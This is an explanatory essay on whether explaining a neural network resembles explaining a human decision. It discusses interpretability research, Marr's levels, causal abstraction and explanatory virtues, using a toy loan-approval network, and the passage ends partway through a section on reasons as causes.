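# Is explaining a neural network like explaining a human decision?

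## The comparison and the ideas needed to judge it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs through many simple calculations. The settings for those calculations come from training on examples, not from a programmer. Chatbots use such networks, as do systems that read medical scans or score loan applications. People affected by these systems often want to know why a network gave one output rather than another. Its developers can look up every number inside it and still have trouble answering. Some of them reply that humans are no easier to understand, since nobody knows which nerve cells produced a judge's ruling or a doctor's advice, yet people ask for explanations of both and generally accept what they hear.

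On 30 May 2024, Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, interviewed Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, by video link at the AI for Good summit in Geneva. Thompson asked about interpretability, the problem of understanding how a model arrives at its outputs, and Altman said that OpenAI had certainly not solved it. Thompson then asked whether that was an argument against releasing new and more powerful models. Altman replied that nobody understands Thompson's brain "at a neuron-by-neuron level" either, but that people can still follow some rules, and others can ask them to explain why they think something. He added that there are other ways to understand a system, and that the behaviour of OpenAI's models was "extremely well characterized" (Digital Watch, *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)*, 2024).

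Software produced that transcript, and it contains errors. A press report of 4 June, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn’t understand how AI works* (2024), gives the same remark about the brain with minor differences in wording. It places the remark after Altman's claim that people generally consider the systems safe and robust, whereas in the transcript the remark comes first, as his direct answer to Thompson's question.

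At Harvard on 1 May, Altman had similarly told Harvard Magazine that people can understand these systems "in important ways", but that he was unsure whether anyone could say exactly what every artificial neuron does, or whether that was the right question to focus on. In Geneva he also told Thompson that it is a mistake to assume that AI systems are human-like in their thinking, capabilities or limitations, and that he tries to think of them as an alien intelligence. This view is in tension with his own comparison. If he is right about this difference, the habits people use to make sense of one another may not work on AI systems.

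Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, drew the parallel in a 2018 interview with WIRED, saying that people cannot explain how they do most of the things they do. He was arguing against requiring developers to explain how their systems work, and he wanted regulators to judge the systems by their performance.

The day after interviewing Altman, Thompson asked Hinton why it is so hard to look inside a network. Hinton's answer, recorded in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), was what he called an extreme case. Suppose a network has to answer yes or no, and the data contain 300,000 weak regularities that favour "no" and 600,000 equally weak ones that favour "yes". The evidence for "yes" is overwhelming, but only when all the regularities are combined, so explaining the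 network's "yes" means going into the 600,000. He concluded that nobody should expect a simple explanation in such a domain. The argument applies only to domains like this, and gives no reason to think that every output of a network rests on evidence so thinly spread.

Hinton's public position on regulation has moved. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, reported his departure from the company. Hinton later said he left partly because of his age and partly to speak freely about the dangers of AI. By April 2026 he was calling for strict regulation, and he told a conference in Geneva that its opponents want "a very fast car with no steering wheel", according to Malay Mail's *‘Like a car with no steering wheel’* (2026). Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* relays a later interview in which he proposed an agency like the American drug regulator.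 Companies would have to give the agency strong statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm before they release it. This is still a demand about performance, so it is consistent with what he said in 2018 about explanations, but it adds an independent judge and requires proof before release.

### Three claims in one comparison

Altman's answer runs together three claims that need separate names:

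- The opacity claim: nobody can read either a brain or a large artificial network at the level of its neurons.
- The higher-level claim: people can nevertheless explain both at some level above the neurons, for instance by the rules they follow.
- The self-report claim: a person and a language model can both report why they did what they did.

None of these claims implies another. A mechanic can explain how a cash register works, although the register can't report anything about itself. A person can report why he chose one car over another when his real reason was different; psychologists call such a sincere but false account confabulation. Someone could also accept the opacity claim and conclude that neither brains nor networks can be explained, which would leave Altman's argument without support.

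The three claims also need different evidence. Experiments that record and disturb nerve cells or artificial units bear on the opacity claim. The higher-level claim depends on whether descriptions in terms of problems, procedures or reasons predict what a system will do when circumstances change. The self-report claim can be tested only by comparing what people and models report with what actually caused their behaviour. Even if all three claims are true, Thompson's question about releasing stronger models remains partly open, because Altman's assurance that the behaviour is well characterised is a claim about testing, which neither requires nor gives an explanation of how the models work.

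### Artificial units and nerve cells

"Neuron" can mean a nerve cell or a unit in an artificial network, and the comparison trades on the shared word. The basic design of artificial networks has stayed the same since their origins, as Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, explain. One-way links connect simple units. Each link has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The number that a unit passes on is its activation, and it depends on the weighted sum of the activations coming in:

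activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and f is a fixed rule. One common rule leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative sum with zero.

If a unit has two inputs, with weights of 2 and −1 and no constant, then inputs of 0.8 and 0.5 give a sum of 1.6 − 0.5, and the activation is 1.1. Raising the first input by 0.1 raises the activation by 0.2. If the second input is 2 instead, the sum is 1.6 − 2, which is negative, so the unit outputs zero. Raising the first input by 0.1 then changes nothing, because the sum is still below zero. The effect of the first input therefore depends on the second.

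Hinton told Thompson that an observer has some chance of interpreting a unit attached directly to a network's inputs or outputs. He said units deep in the network, several layers from either end, are hard to interpret because the difference each one makes depends on what all the other units are doing, which changes with every input.

A network starts with random weights, and training adjusts them. The basic problem, as Hinton put it on WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), is how to decide whether to strengthen or weaken each connection. The usual method, backpropagation, works backwards from the error on an example to calculate which small change to each weight would reduce that error. Making these small changes over enormous numbers of examples produces the finished network. Hinton told Thompson that in the early days he rigged up a mouse to nudge the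 weights of a small network by hand, and found it really difficult. People don't choose the weights of a modern network, so they can't explain them by recalling what they were for.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or symbol) from the tokens before it. It writes a reply one token at a time, adding each to the text before predicting the next. Developers train it further to follow instructions and to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The model generates these steps token by token, like the rest of its output, so researchers have to find out whether they match the underlying calculations. They nevertheless look like a record of how the model reached its answer. Thompson's next major interview with Altman, The Most Interesting Thing in AI's *Sam Altman on Where AI Models Go Next, with Nicholas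 Thompson* (2026), moves directly from the question of whether understanding is keeping pace with power to one about chain of thought.

A nerve cell is much more complicated than an artificial unit. It receives chemical signals at what are often thousands of junctions, and it fires brief electrical pulses whose rate and timing can both matter. Its branches also do some processing, and chemicals that spread through whole regions of the brain change how it responds. An artificial unit in a language model produces one number each time the network processes a token. Language models also learn from far more words than people do. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates of trillions for a language model and 10 million to 100 million for a human learner. Hinton stressed to Thompson that a digital network can exist in many copies that work in exactly the same way. An experimenter can therefore run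 one copy unchanged and another with a single value altered, which no one can do with a person.

These differences already complicate the opacity claim, because "we don't understand it neuron by neuron" describes a different problem for brains than for artificial networks. Neuroscientists are short of data. David Bau, who studies the insides of AI models at Northeastern University, says in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that it can take five years to look at a handful of neurons in mice, while computer scientists can look at billions of artificial neural signals within minutes. His difficulty is sifting through them. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describe a similar problem in *Decomposing language models into understandable components*. They know the mathematics of a trained network exactly, since each artificial neuron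 does simple arithmetic, but they don't know why that arithmetic results in the behaviour they see.

Researchers disagree about how unreadable artificial neurons are. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, argued in an essay of 15 October 2026 that poor tools had made networks look more opaque than they are. In 2023 he had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using current AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such readings can guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron with an innocent meaning may do something else in combination with others. Altman's premise was a fair summary of the field in 2024, but it may be going out of date for artificial networks.

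### Marr's three levels

Explaining a system "above" its neurons requires a scheme of levels. Most researchers use the one proposed by David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. In his book *Vision* (1982), he argued that a full understanding of any information-processing machine must cover the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. He called these the computational, algorithmic and implementational levels.

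Marr's own example was a cash register. The problem it solves is addition, which he derived from what people regard as a fair bill. A free bag should not change the total, and neither should the order of the goods or splitting them into two piles and paying for each. A customer who returns an item for a refund should have the same amount of money as before she bought it. Addition meets all of these conditions, but multiplication does not, because the free bag would reduce the whole bill to zero.

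None of this determines the procedure. A till that stores prices as decimal digits can add the right-hand column, carry, and move left; another might store them in binary. The procedure doesn't determine the parts either, which may be toothed wheels or a chip. A customer who asks why her bill came to £12 rather than £10 wants to hear about the items and the sum, while someone repairing a jammed drawer needs to know about the wheels. Marr thought that studying only nerve cells couldn't explain perception, just as studying only feathers couldn't explain how birds fly. Altman's remark about other ways to understand a system belongs to the same line of thought.

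Marr's levels apply differently to brains and neural networks, though. Nerve cells are physical parts, so a description of them belongs to Marr's lowest level. An artificial unit is a step in a calculation, and the physical parts are the chips that run it. Griffiths and colleagues accordingly place the processes inside neural networks at the algorithmic level. A "neuron by neuron" account therefore describes the hardware of a brain but something closer to the procedure of a network, in very fine detail, so lacking such an account of a brain is not quite the same as lacking one of a network.

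Griffiths and colleagues also argue that logic and grammar describe the abstract problems that both human minds and language models have to solve, even if neither contains anything like the rules of a logic textbook. An explanation at the level of the problem can therefore fit a person and a model equally well without showing whether they reach their answers in the same way.

The cash register is easy to explain in one respect, because its maker decided that it would add. The developers of a language model decide that it will predict the next token, but that goal is the same whether the model writes a poem or recommends that a bank refuse a loan, so knowing it doesn't explain either output. To explain one of them, someone has to discover what problem the trained network is solving in that case.

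### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right to its audience. An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose a bank asks a language model about a loan application, and the model recommends refusal, giving the applicant's debts as the reason. The bank resubmits the application with the debts halved, and the model still recommends refusal. The bank then restores the debts and changes only the postcode, and the model recommends approval. The original explanation was plausible, since any loan officer might have given it, but it was not faithful, because it was wrong about what decided the case.

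A full list of Hinton's 600,000 weak regularities would have the opposite problem, because it would be faithful but useless. Much the same worry applies to a trace, the complete record of every unit's value while a network produces one output, though whether a trace is an explanation at all is a separate question.

Altman's reply relies on our being able to ask people why they think something. Listeners usually accept the answers, which is good evidence that the answers are plausible. It is weaker evidence that they are faithful, because a listener can hardly ever rerun a friend's decision with one detail changed. The bank can do this with its model as often as it likes.

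## Why a complete record of neuron activity is not yet an explanation

Anyone who has a trained network's weights can produce a trace for any of its outputs by rerunning the input and recording the value of every unit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this trace the "straightforward explanation" of the output. (Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes.) The trace amounts to a formal proof, because a reader who checks the arithmetic line by line has to agree that this input gives this output. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi think traces usually make poor explanations because they are neither concise nor illuminating.

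Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) grant in *Causal Abstraction* that, in one obvious sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a neural network. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) recommended artificial networks to neuroscientists as a practice case for this reason. Researchers know every connection in such a network, how every unit behaves, the learning rule and all the training examples, but they still have to work out what it would mean to understand the network.

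Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), held that a scientific explanation is a sound deduction from premises that include a general law. Critics soon found deductions that fit this definition but explain nothing. For example, you can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow isn't the reason the pole is that tall. The deduction goes from an effect to its cause. A complete record of neuron activity doesn't have this fault, since the activity at each step causes the activity at the next, so it must fail to explain for some other reason.

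### A loan decision and its trace

A network with only two units between input and output is enough to show the problem. It takes an applicant's income x and debt y, both in tens of thousands of pounds, and computes:

h₁ = max(0, x − 2y)

h₂ = max(0, x − 2y − 1)

output = h₁ − h₂

The bank approves the loan if the output is 0.5 or more. Three people apply:

| Applicant | Income | Debt | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Decision |
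|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approved |
| B | 9 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | approved |
| C | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refused |

C earns £50,000 and owes £30,000. The complete trace of C's case is the bottom row of the table: 5, 3, 0, 0, 0. It proves that the bank's rule leads to refusal. But C can't tell from it whether a slightly smaller debt would have been enough, or whether a higher income would have helped.

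C can do better with a little algebra. Both units depend only on x − 2y, the income minus twice the debt, which I will call the margin. If the margin is negative, both units are zero and so is the output. Between 0 and 1, only h₁ is active, and the output equals the margin. Above 1, both units are active but differ by exactly 1, so the output is always 1. The bank therefore approves exactly those applicants whose margin is at least 0.5, meaning their income exceeds twice their debt by £5,000 or more.

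C's margin is −1. With the same income, C would have got the loan with a debt of 2.25 (£22,500); with the same debt, C would have needed an income of 6.5 (£65,000). The rule is about as short as C's trace, but it covers every possible applicant.

### Why more detail can explain less

Hilary Putnam's essay *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975) contains the best-known argument for preferring the higher-level account. It describes a board with a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch high. A cube-shaped peg, slightly less than an inch high, passes through the square hole but not the round one. Someone could describe the peg and board atom by atom and deduce from the laws of physics that the peg never gets through the round hole. Putnam thought this a terrible explanation, if it was one at all. The good explanation is that the peg and board are rigid, and the peg is too wide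 from corner to corner for the round hole. This explanation applies equally well to steel and plastic pegs, while the atomic description applies only to one particular peg.

Traces are limited in the same way. Suppose the bank replaces its network with one in which both units have twice their old values and the output is half the difference between them. In Applicant B's trace, the units change from 5 and 4 to 10 and 8, but the bank still makes the same decisions for the same reason.

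Stephen Yablo's *Mental Causation* (1992) offers a way to judge how much detail is too much. His example is a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. If the pigeon pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since this suggests it would have ignored a scarlet one. The cause in proportion to the effect is that the target was red. "Because it was coloured" would be too general, since the pigeon doesn't peck at blue things.

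Saying that the bank approved B because the margin was 5 is like citing the crimson, since it suggests that a margin of 3 might have led to refusal. "Because h₁ was 5 and h₂ was 4" has the same defect, and "because B had an income" is too vague, since C had one too. The proportionate cause is that the margin was at least 0.5. But the proportionate cause depends on the effect being explained. If someone asks why the output was exactly 1, and not merely high enough for approval, the proportionate cause is that the margin was at least 1.

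A good explanation also depends on the alternative the questioner has in mind. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen pointed out that "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam rather than Eve, why the apple rather than a pear, or why he ate it rather than threw it away. Each version needs a different answer, even though the event is the same. Philosophers call these contrastive questions.

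Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) proposed that an explanation of why one thing happened rather than another must cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of what didn't. One of his examples is paresis, a late stage of syphilis that only a minority of patients develop. If Jones had syphilis and Smith did not, syphilis explains why Jones rather than Smith developed paresis, but not why Jones rather than Doe did, if Doe also had syphilis.

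Suppose C asks why the bank refused C rather than A. They have the same income, so the answer is C's larger debt. If C instead asks about a fourth applicant, whom the bank approved with the same debt as C and an income of 7, the answer is C's lower income. C's trace is the same for both questions, so it can't by itself answer either one. Somebody still has to compare it with the other applicant's trace and pick out the difference.

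James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) ties explanation to intervention, which means changing one variable from outside while holding the rest fixed. Roughly, a variable is a cause of an outcome if some intervention on it would change the outcome. People can predict a storm from a falling barometer, but forcing the needle up doesn't stop the storm, so the barometer isn't a cause of it. In Woodward's view, an explanation should let people say what would have happened if things had been different, and a better explanation lets them answer more such questions.

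We can't answer any of these questions from C's trace alone. The values 0 and 0 are compatible with a rule that refuses everybody. Someone who also has the weights can change the debt to 2.25, run the network again and see the loan approved. In principle, they could answer every question of this kind by rerunning the network, but they wouldn't know the pattern in the answers, so they would have no idea which changes are worth trying. I think a trace falls short of an explanation because nobody has yet worked out which of the facts about causes make a difference and how, even though those facts are all there or can be computed.

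### Testing a higher-level explanation by swapping values

Nobody can do the algebra by hand for a large language model, so researchers have to guess at a higher-level variable and then test whether the network uses it. Geiger and colleagues warn that without such a test, researchers risk telling "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with the network's inner workings. Their theory of causal abstraction defines when a higher-level account counts as a correct simplification.

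It starts with two causal models of the same system: the network with all its units, and a simpler model with a few variables that people can understand. The researcher assigns a separate group of units to each high-level variable and may set some units aside. Next comes a translation rule, which turns the values of each group into a value of its variable. The simpler model is an abstraction of the network if interventions on the two always agree:

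τ(network under intervention i) = simpler model under intervention ω(i)

Here τ translates the network's state into high-level terms, and ω translates the intervention. Changing the units and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and applying it to the simpler model.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. Its three units compute the first number minus the second, the second minus the first (each replaced with zero if negative) and the sum of both. The output is half the total of the three units. For 7 and 4, the units are 3, 0 and 11, and half of 14 is 7. The simpler model has a single yes-or-no variable for whether the first number is at least as large as the second. It returns the first number if yes and the second if no. To get from the network to this model, they drop the unit for the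 sum, merge the other two units into one variable, and then merge that variable's values into yes and no. They prove that any alignment between a network and a simpler model can be broken down into these three operations.

Researchers test a proposed abstraction with a swap, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input and record the values of the relevant units. Then they run it on a second input, but overwrite those units with the recorded values. If the units carry the proposed variable, the output should match what the simpler model predicts when that variable takes its value from the first input and everything else comes from the second. The 2024 survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* describes the swap as the experimental link between a network's internal values and the proposed causal model.

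In the loan network, a swap can support one hypothesis and refute another. Suppose h₁ and h₂ together carry the margin. Then copying both of B's values, 5 and 4, into C's run should lead to approval, because B's margin of 5 is well above the threshold. The output is 1, and the loan is approved as expected. Now suppose h₁ carries the margin on its own. Then copying only A's h₁ into B's run should leave the decision unchanged, because A and B both had margins high enough for approval. But h₂ stays at 4, so the output is 1 − 4 = −3, and the loan is refused.

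Observation alone would have supported the failed hypothesis. For every applicant with a positive margin, h₁ equals the margin, and an observer who recorded only h₁ for a million applicants could predict every decision correctly. The swap created a state, 1 and 4, that no real applicant could produce. It is reasonable to worry, about interventions in general, that a network's behaviour in an impossible state is not very informative. In this case, though, the state is impossible because the two units normally move together, which the claim about h₁ alone left out.

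The hypothesis about both units needs a small correction too. Both units are zero for any margin of zero or less, so they have the same values for C, whose margin is −1, as for someone whose margin is −20. They therefore carry a version of the margin in which all the values from zero down are merged into one. Geiger and colleagues connect this kind of merging to Yablo's pigeon. The values can be merged much further, into "at least 0.5" and "less than 0.5", without losing anything needed to explain the bank's decisions, but this would lose information needed to explain the exact output.

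### Rival answers about which level matters

A swap can test an explanation at any proposed level, but it doesn't determine which level to propose. Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) gives an influential answer based on mechanisms nested inside other mechanisms. A mouse finds its way through a maze partly because its hippocampus forms a map of the maze. The hippocampus forms the map partly because its cells strengthen some of their connections. The cells do this partly because certain molecules in their membranes let charged particles in. Each of these activities is a component of the one before it, and all are equally real. Craver holds that a level is a position within one such hierarchy, and that no single set of levels applies to all of nature.

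Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, apply this to artificial networks. They object to the assumption of a "One True Decomposition", the idea that every network has a single correct division into parts. Researchers often use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to look for features, meaning properties of the input or task that a network represents. The tool returns a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on its settings. Researchers tend to treat this variation as a defect of the method, but Williams and colleagues think it is a defect only if there is a single correct division to find. They would choose a decomposition by its purpose, since the best one for controlling a model's outputs may not be the best one for understanding how it handles new cases or for detecting deception.

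However, purposes can decide only between accounts that pass tests such as the swap test. The claim that h₁ carries the margin alone fails that test, whatever the bank wants to use it for. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat the choice of level as something to test too. A researcher who finds a unit that responds to one thing should check whether the computation survives elsewhere in the network without that unit, and a researcher who finds a pattern across many units should check whether a few of them would be enough. They also cite cases in which the overall procedure stayed much the same across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. The higher-level description is more stable in such cases, which is evidence for it that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes.

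In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) recommend explaining a network by its architecture, training objective, learning rule and the source of its data, rather than by its trained weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code, which researchers understand, can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, that network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to them.

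Their argument is about how far a skill can be compressed into a few rules. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows how many rules unbeatable play at Go would take, but any short list would leave out a lot of useful information. A network that does well in a complicated world has to store many facts about it. People know, for instance, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and they couldn't derive these facts from a general principle.

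Lillicrap and Kording apply the same reasoning to brains, and suggest that neuroscientists ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. They argue that a few averages cannot describe a brain the way temperature and pressure describe a gas, because the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and have no lasting memory, while each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. If they are right, the higher-level claim in Altman's comparison faces the same difficulty for people as for networks.

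Lillicrap and Kording's proposal can't explain why the bank refused C rather than A, because the network's architecture, objective, learning rule and training data are the same for every applicant. It can explain why the network uses income and debt at all, or why a Go program plays better than its predecessor. Lillicrap and Kording also left open that researchers might one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. Since 2019, researchers have found pieces of one for particular tasks and models, and these findings belong with the experiments on artificial networks.

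Training history can explain more than general abilities, though, if researchers change it and observe the effects. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers can measure, repeat and manipulate the training of a language model, unlike the development of a brain. Its example is grokking, whose discovery it attributes to a researcher who forgot to stop a training run before going on holiday. For a long time the network seemed only to memorise its examples, but then it suddenly began to do well on examples it had never seen. Such a shift usually comes with a drop in the network's internal complexity, as if a compact rule had replaced the memorised cases.

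The same approach can help explain a single decision. Suppose the bank retrains its network without a batch of old loan records, and the new network subtracts 1.5 times the debt instead of twice. C's margin becomes 5 − 4.5 = 0.5, and the bank approves the loan. By Woodward's standard, those records were among the causes of the bank's original refusal. Nobody can repeat a loan officer's career with a few clients missing, so this test gives us an advantage in explaining networks, at least in principle, though it is very expensive to run on a large language model.

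Some researchers prefer to study what a system does from the outside. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) treats prompts to a language model as the stimuli of a behavioural science. Holtzman and Tan suggest that if humans met an intelligent alien species, playing card games with it would reveal many things that dissection would miss. They describe work from 2023 and 2024 on early versions of GPT-4, in which researchers first reported striking abilities and others then found their limits by changing one detail at a time. For example, the model could decode a message in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet, but had trouble encoding one. Holtzman and Tan see this approach as a complement to research on model internals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think it is weak because there are far too many possible inputs to test. Any purely behavioural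 account either leaves some of them out or lumps them together, and so may fail on unusual ones.

Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), questions whether the level of description is the main problem. She argues that when scientists use models to learn about the world, their understanding is usually limited by a shortage of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models, which she calls "link uncertainty". A network that classifies skin lesions can help doctors understand melanoma even if its workings stay obscure, because plenty of independent evidence relates the look of a lesion to cancer. A network said to detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces has no such support, and knowing more about its units wouldn't supply it. Hu and colleagues, working in mechanistic interpretability, similarly conclude that a mechanism found inside a model is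 only a source of hypotheses about the world until other evidence supports it.

Sullivan answers a different question from C's. C wants to know why the network's output led to a refusal, and the margin rule explains that completely. Finding out whether borrowers with small margins are really more likely to default requires loan records. An explanation can be faithful even if the decision it explains is unjustified, just as a loan officer can honestly report following a bad rule.

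### What a higher-level summary can hide

The case for higher-level explanations has so far relied on summaries that leave out only irrelevant details. A reductionist can reply that nobody knows in advance which details are irrelevant. Elliott Sober defended the detailed explanation of Putnam's peg on different grounds in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (1999). He argued that it does explain why the peg gets stuck, and that preferring the more general account to the deeper one is a matter of taste.

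With a trained network, more than taste can be at stake. Give the bank's network a third unit:

h₃ = max(0, x − 2y − 50)

output = h₁ − h₂ − h₃

For nearly all applicants, h₃ is zero and the margin rule works as before. But suppose someone applies with an income of £700,000 and a debt of £50,000. The margin is 70 − 10 = 60, the three units are 60, 59 and 10, and the output is −9, so the bank refuses one of its safest applicants. Nothing in the summary reveals this, but the trace of that application includes the h₃ value of 10 that caused the refusal. The equivalent in a language model might be a harmful output that only one unusual prompt produces.

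The example also shows the limits of the reply. C's trace would contain another zero, as would the trace of every other ordinary applicant. A complete record of the cases a bank has already seen can therefore be as uninformative about the rare case as any summary. To find the problem in advance, someone has to study the weights or test the network on a very wealthy applicant. The reductionist is right that summaries can hide things, but that is a reason to check them against the weights and unusual inputs, not to accept the traces as the explanation.

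How much a rare failure counts depends on how researchers score the fit between a summary and a network. Exact abstraction is all or nothing, so Geiger and colleagues also define a graded version, which measures how much the summary and the network differ over a range of interventions. Researchers can average these differences. If one applicant in 100,000 has a margin large enough to trigger the extra unit, the margin rule still gets 99.999% of decisions right. They can also take the worst case, an option from earlier work by Sander Beckers and colleagues, and then the margin rule fails as soon as the wealthy applicant is included. The average is enough for an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her ordinary application, but it may not be enough for someone deciding whether to release a powerful model.

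### Criteria for a good explanation, and where they conflict

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect criteria from several traditions in the philosophy of science and call them explanatory virtues. They mean properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, as opposed to more pleasing, which is a separate matter that psychologists study. Two conditions come first. A mechanistic explanation, one that cites parts, what each part does and how they are organised, has to give a step-by-step causal account, and it has to make predictions that could turn out false. Explanations that meet these conditions can then be better or worse in other respects:

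- *Accuracy* is the probability of the observed data if the explanation is true. For the loan network, it measures how well an explanation fits the decisions already on record.
- *Fruitfulness* is the same measure applied to new data, such as next year's applicants.
- *Simplicity* has several versions. One counts the things that an explanation mentions, another measures the length of the explanation in bits, and a third uses the length of the shortest program that could generate it.
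- *Unification* is the ability to connect observations that would otherwise look unrelated.
- An explanation is *hard to vary* if no small change would improve it.
- A *nomological* explanation appeals to general laws, as opposed to regularities that happen to hold by accident.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a formula for the fifth of these, being hard to vary: hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E. An explanation E is hard to vary if every small edit lowers this score. For example, moving the margin rule's threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 makes it a less accurate explanation of the original network, because it then gets some approvals wrong. Adding "except on Tuesdays" makes the rule more complex and, unless the bank refuses loans on Tuesdays, less accurate. An explanation is not hard to vary if its author could patch it in a dozen ways after every failure, because some of those edits would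 not lower its score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing between explanations, which is sometimes necessary because more than one explanation can fit the same network.

A trace does badly on most of these counts. It is perfectly accurate for one run but not fruitful, because it can't be used to predict anything about the next applicant. The virtues can also conflict, most obviously accuracy and simplicity. The margin rule for the three-unit network is simple but slightly wrong. Adding "unless the margin is above 50.5" makes it exact but a little longer. In a network with thousands of such exceptions, each correction would bring a smaller gain in accuracy, and at some point the explanation would be as hard to follow as the weights.

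The method of compact proofs, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss at length, makes this trade-off measurable. A researcher turns an explanation into a proof that the network reaches at least a certain level of performance on a set of inputs. A better explanation gives a tighter guarantee and a proof that needs less computation. At one extreme, a brute-force proof runs the network on every input, which amounts to repeating the trace for each one. For incomes and debts from zero to £500,000 in steps of £1,000, that would take 251,001 runs of the loan network, and the result would be exact. An argument from the margin would need only a few cases, because it treats all applicants with a margin above 1 alike. Nobody yet knows how to scale compact proofs to large models while keeping a useful guarantee.

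Similar conflicts affect explanations by circuits, sets of connected units or features that together carry out a step of the computation. Researchers want a circuit to reproduce the network's behaviour, include everything relevant and leave out everything else, but they can't always have all three. For example, a backup component that takes over only when another one fails adds nothing to ordinary outputs, so leaving it out makes the circuit simpler. But the circuit then behaves differently from the network when someone disables the main component.

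Different measures of simplicity can favour different descriptions. Sparse autoencoders usually favour descriptions that use few features at a time. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, measuring the length of the whole description in bits instead avoids some of the unwanted splitting of features into ever narrower ones. This partly answers Williams and colleagues by giving researchers a principled reason to prefer one decomposition, but only after they have agreed on what simplicity is. Brevity also isn't sufficient, since a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

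The criteria from earlier philosophers also conflict with some of these. The best answer to C's question about A is "your debt was larger", which is proportionate to the contrast and very short. But it would be useless to a regulator who wants to know how the bank treats everyone and therefore needs the margin rule with its exceptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right degree of precision depends on what the explanation is for. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob, another interpretability researcher, who says that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision".

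The severity of these conflicts in large models depends on whether the models' behaviour can be described both briefly and accurately. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the name "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" for the hope that humans can understand everything important in such systems. They present it as a conjecture, without argument, and say their field could not succeed unless at least a weak version of it were true. Lillicrap and Kording's comparison of tic-tac-toe with Go suggests that whether a short, accurate description exists may vary from task to task.

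## Whether a network can be explained by reasons, as a person is

People seldom explain one another's decisions with anything as exact as the bank's margin rule. If a loan officer had refused C, her colleagues might say that she believed C could not keep up the repayments and that she wanted to protect the bank's money. This is a reason explanation. It cites the officer's belief and what she wanted, without mentioning her nerve cells, and shows that the refusal was sensible given both. It also lets C argue that the belief is false or that it is a poor reason to refuse anyone.

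Altman's remark that we can ask people why they think something was about explanations by reasons. Whether such explanations suit a network depends partly on what we claim about a person when we explain her action by her reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether this includes any claim about what caused the action.

### Are reasons causes?

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies in a special sense, where the answer gives a reason for acting. Someone who knocks a cup off a table because a noise made her jump can name the cause, but she had no reason to do it. The essay *Intention and Reasons for Action* discusses another of Anscombe's examples, a killer who answers "because he killed my father". This is his motive and his reason, and it shows that he was taking revenge, but in Anscombe's view it is not a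 cause. Asking "Why?" repeatedly can also bring out a series of means and ends. For example, a man moves his arm to work a pump, and he works the pump to fill a tank. Thompson (1998), in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, points out that this series reverses the agent's own reasoning, which goes from the end to the means.

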